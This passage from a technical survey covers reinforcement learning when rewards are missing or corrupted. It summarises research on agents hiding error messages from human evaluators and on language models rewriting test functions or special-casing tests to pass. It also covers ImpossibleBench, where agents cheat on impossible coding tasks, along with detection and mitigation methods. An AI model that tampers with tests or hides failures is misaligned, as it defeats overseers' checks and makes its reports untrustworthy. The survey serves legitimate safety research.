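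Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that, for an unknown reason, the game did not count the jump as a lost life, so the agent could repeat it indefinitely. They describe this as a known bug. The preprint of the paper, *Back to Basics* (2018), instead says that the agent did lose a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to win another.

Only the published explanation involves missing feedback. If the preprint was right, the game recorded every death correctly, and the agent gained more from dying than it lost. The published version is probably more reliable because it is later and identifies the behaviour as a known bug, though it does not show how the bug works.

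The difference affects how a designer could fix the behaviour. The researchers deliberately let each episode run through several lives so that agents could learn strategies spanning them. If the preprint's explanation is correct, ending the episode at the first lost life would stop the behaviour. If the game never registers the death, that rule would have no effect, and the designer would have to detect the fall some other way or stop rewarding the agent for enemies killed by the fall.

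## Formal models in which rewards go unobserved

The two accounts of the Qbert agent disagree about whether the game registered its deaths. Standard reinforcement learning cannot represent that disagreement because it assumes that the agent sees the true reward after every action. The models in this section include a true reward even when the agent, or the person evaluating it, cannot see it. Researchers can use them to work out when a better learning algorithm makes up for missing feedback and when only more observation will help.

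### Filling in a missing reward

An agent that sees no reward for a step still has to use some number for that step in its calculations. Suppose it must spend ten steps in one of two rooms, and that later rewards are not discounted. Room A gives a visible reward of −0.5 per step. Room B gives −1 per step, but the agent can't see it.

If the agent treats missing rewards as zero, it records −5 for A and 0 for B. It chooses B, where its true total is −10. If it instead knows that no reward is lower than −2 and assumes that every missing reward is that low, it records −20 for B, chooses A and loses only 5 points.

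The worst-case rule makes the opposite error if B is a good room. If B gives +1 per step, the agent still records −20 for it and stays in A, where it gets −5 instead of the +10 it would have got in B. Treating unobserved rewards as zero would have sent it to B, but only by luck.

| How the agent fills in B's reward | Total recorded for B | True result if B gives −1 | True result if B gives +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
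| Zero | 0 | Chooses B, gets −10 | Chooses B, gets +10 |
| Worst possible value, −2 | −20 | Chooses A, gets −5 | Chooses A, gets −5 |
| Average from earlier visits when the reward was visible | −10 or +10 | Chooses A, gets −5 | Chooses B, gets +10 |

The last rule is right both times, but it needs earlier visits when the agent could see the reward. The worst-case rule needs a correct lower limit. If the designer wrongly set the limit at −0.4, the agent would record −4 for B and choose it.

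An agent can lose less by checking a reward than by guessing it. Suppose the agent can give up 0.2 points to see B's reward for one step, then switch rooms freely. If B is bad, the agent ends up with −5.7, 0.7 worse than staying in A. If B is good, it ends up with 9.8, 14.8 better than staying in A. If these are the only two possibilities, checking raises the agent's average total whenever the chance that B is good exceeds about 4.5 percent.

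### Rewards that exist but are not shown

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and rewards. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, add a monitor, a second process that determines what the agent sees of the reward. The environment produces a reward rᵉ at every step, but the agent receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "no reading". The monitor has its own states and its own reward rᵐ, which is often a charge for using it. The agent should maximise the expected value of

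(r₁ᵉ + r₁ᵐ) + γ(r₂ᵉ + r₂ᵐ) + γ²(r₃ᵉ + r₃ᵐ) + …

This total includes the environment rewards that the agent never saw. In the paper's example, a household robot gets feedback from its owner. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is as bad as if the owner had been home.

A missing reward also differs from a sparse one. In a task with sparse rewards, most steps give a reward of zero and the agent can rely on that zero, but if the agent sees ⊥, the reward could be anything. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a task in which the agent loses points for monitoring its rewards. The best policy never turns monitoring on, because the agent earns the reward at the goal whether or not it sees it.

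An example from Parisi and colleagues shows how treating an unobserved reward as zero can mislead an agent. The agent moves between places A, B and C, and can ask for monitoring on any move without losing points. A round trip between B and C gains 1 point and loses 1. A round trip between A and B loses 10 points in one direction and gains 2 in the other. If the agent asks for monitoring only on the move that gains 2, the trip between A and B appears to be worth 2 points, although its true value is −8.

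They then compared five ways of treating ⊥ in three versions of a 3×3 grid. The agent started in the top-left cell, earned 1 point for reaching the goal and had at most 50 steps. In the "simple" grid, it could give up 0.2 points to see the reward for a step. The "penalty" grid added cells where the agent lost 10 points. In the "button" grid, the agent switched monitoring on or off by pressing a button in one cell, and lost 0.2 points for every step with monitoring on.

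All five methods were variants of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. Parisi and colleagues trained each one for 10,000 steps and repeated the training 100 times. Each method always arrived at the same kind of policy.

| Treatment of a missing reward | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | Not optimal | Not optimal | Not optimal |
| Skip the update | Not optimal | Not optimal | Not optimal |
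| Keep separate estimates for task and monitor, add them to choose an action | Optimal | Optimal | Not optimal |
| Keep separate estimates, choose the task action first | Optimal | Optimal | Not optimal |
| Fill it in from a learned average | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

The agents that treated an unobserved reward (⊥) as zero walked over the penalty cells with monitoring off and turned it on to collect the goal reward. Agents that instead skipped the update when the reward was unobserved learned to keep monitoring on all the time, even though it carried a negative reward. In the button grid, these agents moved at random whenever monitoring was off, because they had learned nothing in that condition.

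Adding the two estimates left the agent stuck in the top-left cell when monitoring was on. The task estimate there was highest for going down, along the safe path. The monitor estimate was highest for going right, across the penalty cells, because ending the episode quickly would stop the loss of 0.2 points per step for monitoring. The sum was highest for going up or left, so the agent pushed against the wall and kept losing points. The fifth method solved the same grid, so the reward did not cause the failure.

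That method keeps a running average of the rewards the agent has seen for each action in each cell, and uses the average whenever the current reward is missing. The average does not depend on whether monitoring is on, so a penalty that the agent saw once with monitoring on still counts when monitoring is off.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy under three assumptions, given enough exploration and suitable learning rates. The agent must be able to get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other. It must be able to see every reward under some condition of the monitor. The monitor must be truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or ⊥. They do not claim that these assumptions are necessary. The method also learns more slowly than an agent that always sees the reward, which learned up to twice as fast when rewards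 were noisy.

### Rewards that the agent can never see

If even one reward can never be seen, no algorithm can guarantee an optimal policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) calls such tasks unsolvable and sets a different target for them, using the worst-case rule from the two rooms. The target is the best policy for one particular task. Of all the tasks that would look the same to the agent, it is the one in which every never-visible reward has its lowest possible value.

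Kazemipour and colleagues give an example with three choices. One leads to gold and another to a snake. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. An agent that assumes the worst takes the gold even if the treasure is there. Kazemipour and colleagues accept this loss because no amount of experience could reveal the treasure.

However, an agent that assumes the worst from the start may never visit places where the reward is merely hard to see. The usual remedy is an exploration bonus such as β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen a reward and β sets the size of the bonus. If a reward is never visible, the bonus doesn't shrink because N doesn't grow, so the agent keeps going back.

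The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues therefore assigns the lowest possible value to any reward it hasn't yet observed, but alternates this with a separate exploration routine for observing every reward that can be observed. It learned faster than an earlier method in more than four dozen benchmarks. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much experience it needs, which holds whether or not the task is solvable.

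An agent might also predict a hidden reward from similar situations. Parisi and colleagues suggest that a robot penalised for spilling water while washing dishes might learn not to spill it while watering plants, even if nobody ever watches it water them. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies this with function approximation, in which the agent learns a general formula, such as a neural network, instead of a separate entry for each state. Whether generalising helps depends on how alike the situations are. In the two-room example, an agent that generalised from A to B would predict −0.5 for both rooms and have no reason to prefer either.

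### Rewards that may be false

Most of the exploits in evolved programs and game-playing agents came with no ⊥. The boat in CoastRunners received ordinary points for circling. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this situation by giving each state s a true reward Ṙ(s), between 0 and 1, and a corruption function Cₛ. The agent observes

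R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

In an uncorrupted state, Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged. A gap in scoring corresponds to a Cₛ that returns the same number whatever the true reward is. The paper's example is a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy would have. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

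The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true totals over t steps add up to t. A policy that collects 0.9t in one world collects only 0.1t in the other, and the agent cannot tell from its observations which world it is in. Even if the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for cakes may be the false one.

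Learning is possible only if something limits the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designer has made some states safe and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They add conditions that should make the task easier: the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and many states have high rewards.

Even so, they construct tasks in which an ordinary reward-maximising agent has an average regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 25 risky states, that is 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones does just as badly, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt, however well it reasons about the same data. This is a worst-case result, and regret will be lower on many tasks.

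In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so nothing contradicts a false report. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. They prove that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. With one corrupt state, three observing states are enough, because at least two of them must report the true reward.

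The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the report. This assumption fits a faulty sensor but not a badly chosen score. The scoring in CoastRunners would have favoured the lagoon from every position on the course, so a majority vote would have produced the same error.

Everitt and colleagues also examine a method that needs no extra information, called quantilisation. Instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold. Under the easy conditions and with the right threshold, its average regret is at most

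1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

where |S| is the number of states. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06.

The experiment testing this used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, between one and four goal tiles gave 0.9, and the rest gave 0.1. Each agent was run 100 times for a million steps. With four goal tiles, Q-learning observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was 0.009 because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilising agents observed about the same average reward, but their true average was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold.

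With one goal tile, the quantilising agents earned 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These results are odd because only the goal and the corrupt tile exceed any of the thresholds, so picking between them at random should give about 0.45 each time. Everitt and colleagues do not explain the difference. The method relies on good states outnumbering corrupt ones, so it would do little for an agent that could score well by pressing against any wall.

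### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of attempts, and training favours the behaviour they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the agent sees everything but these people see only a partial record, such as a log file.

In their model, the human sees observations o, forms a belief about what probably happened, and estimates the return of each attempt by averaging over that belief. The human prefers one attempt to another with probability

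σ(β(estimate for o − estimate for o′))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β measures how consistently the human picks the attempt with the higher estimate. Standard training takes these choices as if the human had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and a record that depends only on what happened, it selects the policy whose record looks best to the human.

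Such a policy can go wrong in two ways. In "deceptive inflation", it looks better to the human than a truly optimal policy does, and the human overestimates it more. In "overjustification", it reduces the human's underestimates but achieves less than the optimal policy. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues prove that if the trained policy isn't truly optimal, and the optimal policy isn't the one that looks best, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

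In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. The agent can discard any error messages by adding a short instruction to a command. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the human reading it cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

Suppose, for illustration, that skipping CUDA is worth 0 points, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the human sees an empty log and assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to skipped CUDA, their estimate of the outcome is −6p. Hiding an error therefore gets a higher estimate than showing it whenever p is below 5/6. At p = 0.5 the estimate is −3, so the agent gains 2 points in the human's estimate by making the true outcome 1 point worse.

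In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical computing. By default the log records only errors, so it stays empty whether an installation succeeds or the agent skips it. The agent can also turn on a long, detailed log, which the human dislikes reading.

Lang and colleagues simulated a human with known beliefs and compared standard training with a version that took those beliefs into account.

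| Task and chance of success | Human's belief about an empty log | Standard training | Training that models the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs openly | Skips it (optimal) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Skips it | Installs with default log (optimal) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Installs with detailed log | Installs with default log (optimal) |

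The agent in the third row resembles the evolved programs that passed their tests by doing nothing. A trusting human reads the empty log as success, so the agent gets credit for an installation it never attempted. In the second row, the human is suspicious of an empty log, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail just to put something in the log.

Modelling the human's beliefs gave the optimal policy in three of the four cases, but Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. The human's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two outcomes, and many reward functions fit those choices equally well, including some that still favour hiding errors. Somebody would have to see which command the agent ran to tell the two outcomes apart.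 In the NumPy task, by contrast, the choices are enough to work out the true return, up to a constant that doesn't affect the best policy, so better learning is enough.

### What the designer has to know in advance

All of these repairs depend on the designer knowing something about where feedback is missing. A monitored process needs a monitor that reports ⊥ instead of a number when the reward is unobserved. Kazemipour and colleagues say they assume truthfulness to exclude cases such as a monitor that always returns zero, but many flawed scores give just such a false zero. Everitt and colleagues must assume safe states or a limit on the number of corrupt states, and a designer who had not noticed a loophole could easily set that limit too low.

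To infer the return from human feedback, the designer must know what evaluators believe when they see a given record. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that these beliefs differ from person to person, and that in complex settings people don't form beliefs about everything that happened. They prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided that the choices would determine the return if the beliefs were known exactly. Their experiments used a simulated human whose beliefs they set themselves, so the results don't show how accurately anyone could measure real people's beliefs.

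The objection is weaker when software can detect that a measurement has failed. The designer then doesn't have to list the gaps beforehand, because an agent can learn from experience where ⊥ appears. Software could have detected GenProg's missing test files, for example, and a robot's sensor can report that an object is out of range.

In CoastRunners, however, every reward was a valid number, so nothing in the game could have produced a ⊥. People could detect the mistake only by comparing the boat's behaviour with what they had wanted it to do.

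## Language-model training when an answer is cut off or a problem is never solved

A language model trained with verifiable rewards also receives a valid number for every answer. An automatic check typically gives 0 to an answer with one slip near the end, nonsense, an answer cut off at the length limit, and an honest "I don't know". How these zeros change the model depends on what training compares them with.

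### One pass among eight answers

Group-relative scoring, which the algorithm GRPO uses, compares a model's answers to the same problem with one another. The model writes several answers, the check scores each one, and every answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage, whether positive or negative, has a stronger effect.

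Suppose the model writes eight answers, and each earns 1 for passing the check and 0 for failing. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The passing answer gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

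If k of G answers pass, each passing answer gets √((G − k)/k). That is 1 when four of eight pass and 0.38 when seven do, so training reinforces a passing answer more strongly when fewer answers pass. This is useful if the only passing answer is a real solution. But if the model cannot solve the problem, only a wrong answer can pass the check, and that answer receives all of the positive signal. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong but passing, a group of eight contains at least one such answer about 7.7 percent of the time.

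The training method in *DAPO* (2025) drops every problem on which all 16 sampled answers pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Those problems add nothing to the update and make it noisier. As a side effect, the method trains on an unsolvable problem only when some answer wrongly passes the check.

### Three ways to score an unfinished answer

Developers limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may write per answer. As with time limits in classical reinforcement learning, they must decide how to score an attempt that the limit cuts off.

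The simplest way to handle a cut-off answer is to score it as wrong. *DAPO* describes this as the default and objects that it can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. Scoring this way also selects against long answers in general. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens, and about a tenth of the answers hit it at the start of training. The share fell later, apparently because the model adapted to the limit. Adapting this way saves computing time but may hold the model back on problems that need longer answers.

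A gradual length penalty gives the model feedback before its answers reach the cutoff. In *DAPO*, answers of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty. Over the next 4,096 tokens the penalty rises linearly from 0 to 1, and generation stops at 20,480 tokens. The correctness check gives +1 for a right answer and −1 otherwise, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 and a cut-off answer without a result scores −2.

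The third choice, overlong filtering, leaves cut-off answers out of the update. The table shows all three treatments of the same group of eight answers: one short and right, four finished but wrong, and three cut off. In the last row, the mean and standard deviation come from only the five finished answers.

| Treatment of cut-off answers | Advantage of the right answer | Of each wrong answer | Of each cut-off answer |
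|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Gradual penalty | +2.29 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
| Left out | +2.00 | −0.50 | No update |

With the gradual penalty, training slightly reinforces finished wrong answers, because the cut-off answers lower the group mean to below the wrong answers' scores. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this effect and the reverse, in which a right but long answer gets a negative advantage. It proposes limiting the advantages so that they are always positive for right answers and never positive for wrong ones.

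When training excludes cut-off answers, as in the last row, it makes completed wrong answers less likely without discouraging answers that run to the length limit. This is another case of stopped measurement, since a model that cannot solve a problem avoids the negative signal by writing until it reaches the limit.

In the ablations in *DAPO*, both alternatives to the default improved results. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Filtering raised the score to 36, a change unrelated to length raised it to 38, and the gradual penalty raised it to 41. Each change was added to the earlier ones, so the gains of 6 points from filtering and 3 from the penalty are not directly comparable.

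In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) later tested filtering and the gradual penalty separately, adding each to the rest of the *DAPO* method and training a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle. Neither helped. Filtering produced the longest answers and the gradual penalty the shortest, which they say limited exploration. However, their penalty was much harsher than the original. It covered the last 2,048 tokens of a 3,072-token limit, so by the *DAPO* formula it began a third of the way to the limit.

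*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested filtering at each stage of a training run that raised the token limit from stage to stage. In the final stage, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, training without filtering gave better results and shorter answers. The best treatment may therefore depend on the limit. When a low limit cuts off many promising answers, scoring them all as wrong adds a lot of noise. An answer still unfinished at a high limit is more likely to be a bad one.

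### Whether leaving answers out encourages rambling

The clearest argument that it does comes from PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction instead of a group mean as the baseline for each answer. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens if both networks are trained without the cut-off answers.

For a given problem, let P be the probability that the model finishes its answer. Let S be the expected reward from finished answers, counting cut-off answers as zero. The average reward among finished answers is then S/P. If ∇ stands for the change with respect to the model's weights, the quotient rule gives

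∇(S/P) = (∇S − (S/P) ∇P) / P

A critic trained only on finished answers learns to predict S/P. With that prediction as the baseline, the average update from finished answers equals the right-hand side. Training therefore raises S/P, which can rise because the model solves more problems or because it finishes fewer of its failing attempts.

Suppose the model finishes 80 of 100 attempts and gets 32 right, so S/P is 32/80, or 0.4. If 40 of the 48 wrong attempts instead run to the limit, the model finishes only 40 attempts but still gets 32 right, so S/P doubles to 32/40, or 0.8.

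The derivation treats a whole answer as one action and assumes a perfectly accurate critic. Zhou and colleagues note that the result need not hold exactly token by token. They tested it by training a 9-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they excluded cut-off answers from both networks' training, the reward among finished answers rose while the share of cut-off answers approached 100 percent. The trend was similar on a mathematics task.

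Training was also unstable when cut-off answers were kept everywhere, and the reward collapsed repeatedly. The best of the three versions left them out when updating the model but kept them when training the critic. The baseline then reflects the chance of not finishing, so training favours finishing as long as finished answers score better on average. Even this version had a burst of cut-off answers near step 160, so Zhou and colleagues changed the critic further.

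The same distinction matters for group-relative scoring. Suppose a group has two right answers, two wrong ones and four cut-off ones, and only the right answers earn a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. If the mean covers only the finished answers, it is 0.5. The finished answers then score +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero, so there is no overall push towards finishing. If the mean covers all eight answers, it is 0.25, and the finished answers score +0.75, +0.75, −0.25 and −0.25. These add up to +1, which favours finishing even though the cut-off answers produce no update themselves. *DAPO* mentions only masking the loss of cut-off answers, so it may have kept them in the mean. That could be one reason filtering worked better there than elsewhere.

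He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found much the same pattern with group-relative scoring. When they left cut-off answers out, accuracy on finished answers rose, but overall accuracy fell and the "clip ratio", apparently the share of cut-off answers, increased. They chose to penalise cut-off answers because this did not hinder later improvement and made the model use fewer tokens.

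Results were mixed in *Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques for training reasoning models. Filtering led to longer answers under a limit of 20,000 tokens but shorter ones in another setting. The study also suggests that filtering helped models distinguish finished answers from truncated ones.

Answers can also grow longer for other reasons. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that answers grew during training even on easy problems where every answer was right, so that all the advantages were zero and training on those problems did not favor longer answers. The use of words such as "however" and "wait" grew too. The paper attributes this to habits that the model learns on hard problems and carries over to easy ones.

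A separate weakness of GRPO's original formula is that it divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. *DAPO* reports that this failed to suppress gibberish and repetition in long answers, and weights all tokens equally instead.

In several experiments, cut-off answers became more common after they were left out of training, and the derivation explains why. It is less clear that the extra text is rambling, because most of these studies measured length or the share of cut-off answers, and a model that keeps working on a hard problem also writes more. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the extra text contributes to the solution.

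### "I don't know" as an answer

A model can also stop early and say that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading discourages this. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

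"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Some of the ten use a language model as the grader, which may mark a confident bluff as correct.

Their remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess earns on average

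p − (1 − p)c

This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the designer sets c/(1 + c) = t, which gives

c = t/(1 − t)

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but that would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The table shows the average score for a guess, while abstaining always scores 0.

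| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Several national exams have already used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold. Otherwise, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on a hidden penalty, and neither model can adapt to it. They also want the penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate test for hallucinations would have little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

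Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits to grading answers as right, wrong or "I don't know". These categories treat a trivial slip and a dangerous falsehood alike. They also don't fit a biography that mixes true and false claims, or a model that expresses doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. Ideally the penalty for an error would match the harm it causes, but the harm depends on the user and the application, so any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The threshold rule also works only if a model can tell how likely it is to be right, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can.

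The proposal is about testing models, but developers could also use its scoring rule as a training reward. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem it cannot solve. Seven are wrong and lose 3 points each, while the eighth abstains and scores 0. The abstention then gets an advantage of +2.65. Without the rule, only an answer that fooled the check could get that advantage. The rule would not stop such an answer, because it would still score 1, which is more than the abstention scores.

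Training with the penalty could also make a model stop attempting problems that it could have learned to solve. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is right 30 percent of the time loses an average of 1.8 points per guess, so it learns to abstain. Once all eight answers in a group abstain, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The Gran Turismo cars that stood still to avoid a collision penalty had the same difficulty. Starting with a low threshold and raising it as the model improves might help.

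### When exploits appear during training

Under group-relative scoring, exploits should spread fastest on problems where honest answers rarely pass. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this with two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion). The models wrote programs for medium and hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. Wu and Tang also let the models rewrite the function that ran the tests, but never prompted them to do so.

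In roughly the first 10 training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their replacements still contained real checks that their own programs failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and this behavior soon dominated training. The pattern appeared in both models across five random seeds. Wu and Tang suggest that trying to solve the problems taught the models what a passing program looks like, but they do not test this.

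Two further experiments tested whether scarce legitimate reward brought on the exploit. The first switched training to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to rewriting tests, but Llama-3.2, which solved fewer, went back to rewriting them. The second limited how many correct programs could count towards each update, with caps from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner the exploit took over in both models.

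The cap is the better test because easier problems may differ in other ways too. But it applied only to correct programs, so it also increased the exploits' share of each update. The experiment therefore shows the effect of how much reward correct programs receive relative to the exploit, which is how Wu and Tang interpret it too.

A model can come to rely on an exploit even when it can solve many problems honestly. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the text it received. With ordinary training, the measured reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505 and later fell to zero. If the true reward is roughly the share of problems solved, legitimate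 reward was not scarce, but the exploit still yielded nearly twice as much. The experiment did not vary the problems' difficulty, so it does not show whether the exploit would have appeared sooner if legitimate reward had been scarcer.

Both studies tested a remedy that leaves the faulty check in place. To find a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to taking shortcuts, Wu and Tang compared its activity on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they described a shortcut. None of the sentences were about programming. The resulting measure separated exploits from other answers with a score of 97 out of 100, where 50 is chance. During training, they reduced the reward of any answer that scored above its group's average on this measure.

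Wu and Tang report that this suppressed the exploit more robustly than altering the model's activity while it wrote. They also found that ordinary training hardly changed the pattern, but it might change once the model is rewarded less for showing it. An exploit that did not produce the pattern would keep its full reward. They describe taking the measurement at the last token of the prompt, which all answers to the same problem share, so it is unclear how the measure could differ within a group. They acknowledge that it is usually simpler to stop the model from editing the tests.

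Deng and colleagues instead restrict how training can change the model's weights. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its weights move. Later training can move the weights only in those directions. The number of directions is called the rank. They compare this method with two existing ones that make training smoother, gradient regularisation and SAM.

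| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Restricted, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Restricted, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The difference after two passes is large, but the study is preliminary and covers one small model and one loophole. The method also needs clean examples, which developers may not have for a loophole they don't know about. It delays the exploit more than it prevents it. With rank 1, the measured reward had not levelled off at the exploit's value after 400 steps, but the rank 5 and rank 10 versions began to exploit the loophole at about step 200. Given the batch sizes that Deng and colleagues report, two passes take roughly 190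 steps, so the last column of the table shows results from just before that point.

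## Language-model agents given tasks they cannot complete

When a model cannot solve a training problem, it can earn credit only by giving a wrong answer that the check accepts. Models can face the same situation after training, when they work as agents that read files, run commands and try again over many steps. If a task's tests contradict its instructions, a correct program fails the tests, as do an empty program and a message explaining the contradiction. The agent is then in a blocked state, where only an exploit can pass.

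### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts two existing benchmarks to create tasks that agents cannot complete. It uses 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to repair a fault in a real open-source project.

Each task had two impossible versions. In the "one-off" version, a single test required the wrong value. If the instructions implied that f(2) was 4, for example, the test required 5. In the "conflicting" version, the original test remained and a contradictory copy was added, so f(2) had to be both 4 and 5.

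The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the tests on both the known correct repair and the unrepaired code, and discarded any task where either passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off versions and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They could not check the puzzles this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

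The agents could read and edit the tests. They had up to ten submissions, and after each one they learned which tests had failed. The instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the described behaviour. Zhong and colleagues therefore counted every pass as cheating.

The eight models tested, all from 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Opus 4.1 50 percent and o3 49 percent, and the average for all eight models was 38 percent. GPT-4.1 rarely passed. Cheating was less common on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only three of the 103 one-off versions (2.9 percent).

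More capable models generally cheated more, but Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

Agents passed by editing the tests or by writing programs that recognised a particular test, gave different answers to identical calls, or changed what counted as equal. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their passing runs. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 percent of theirs.

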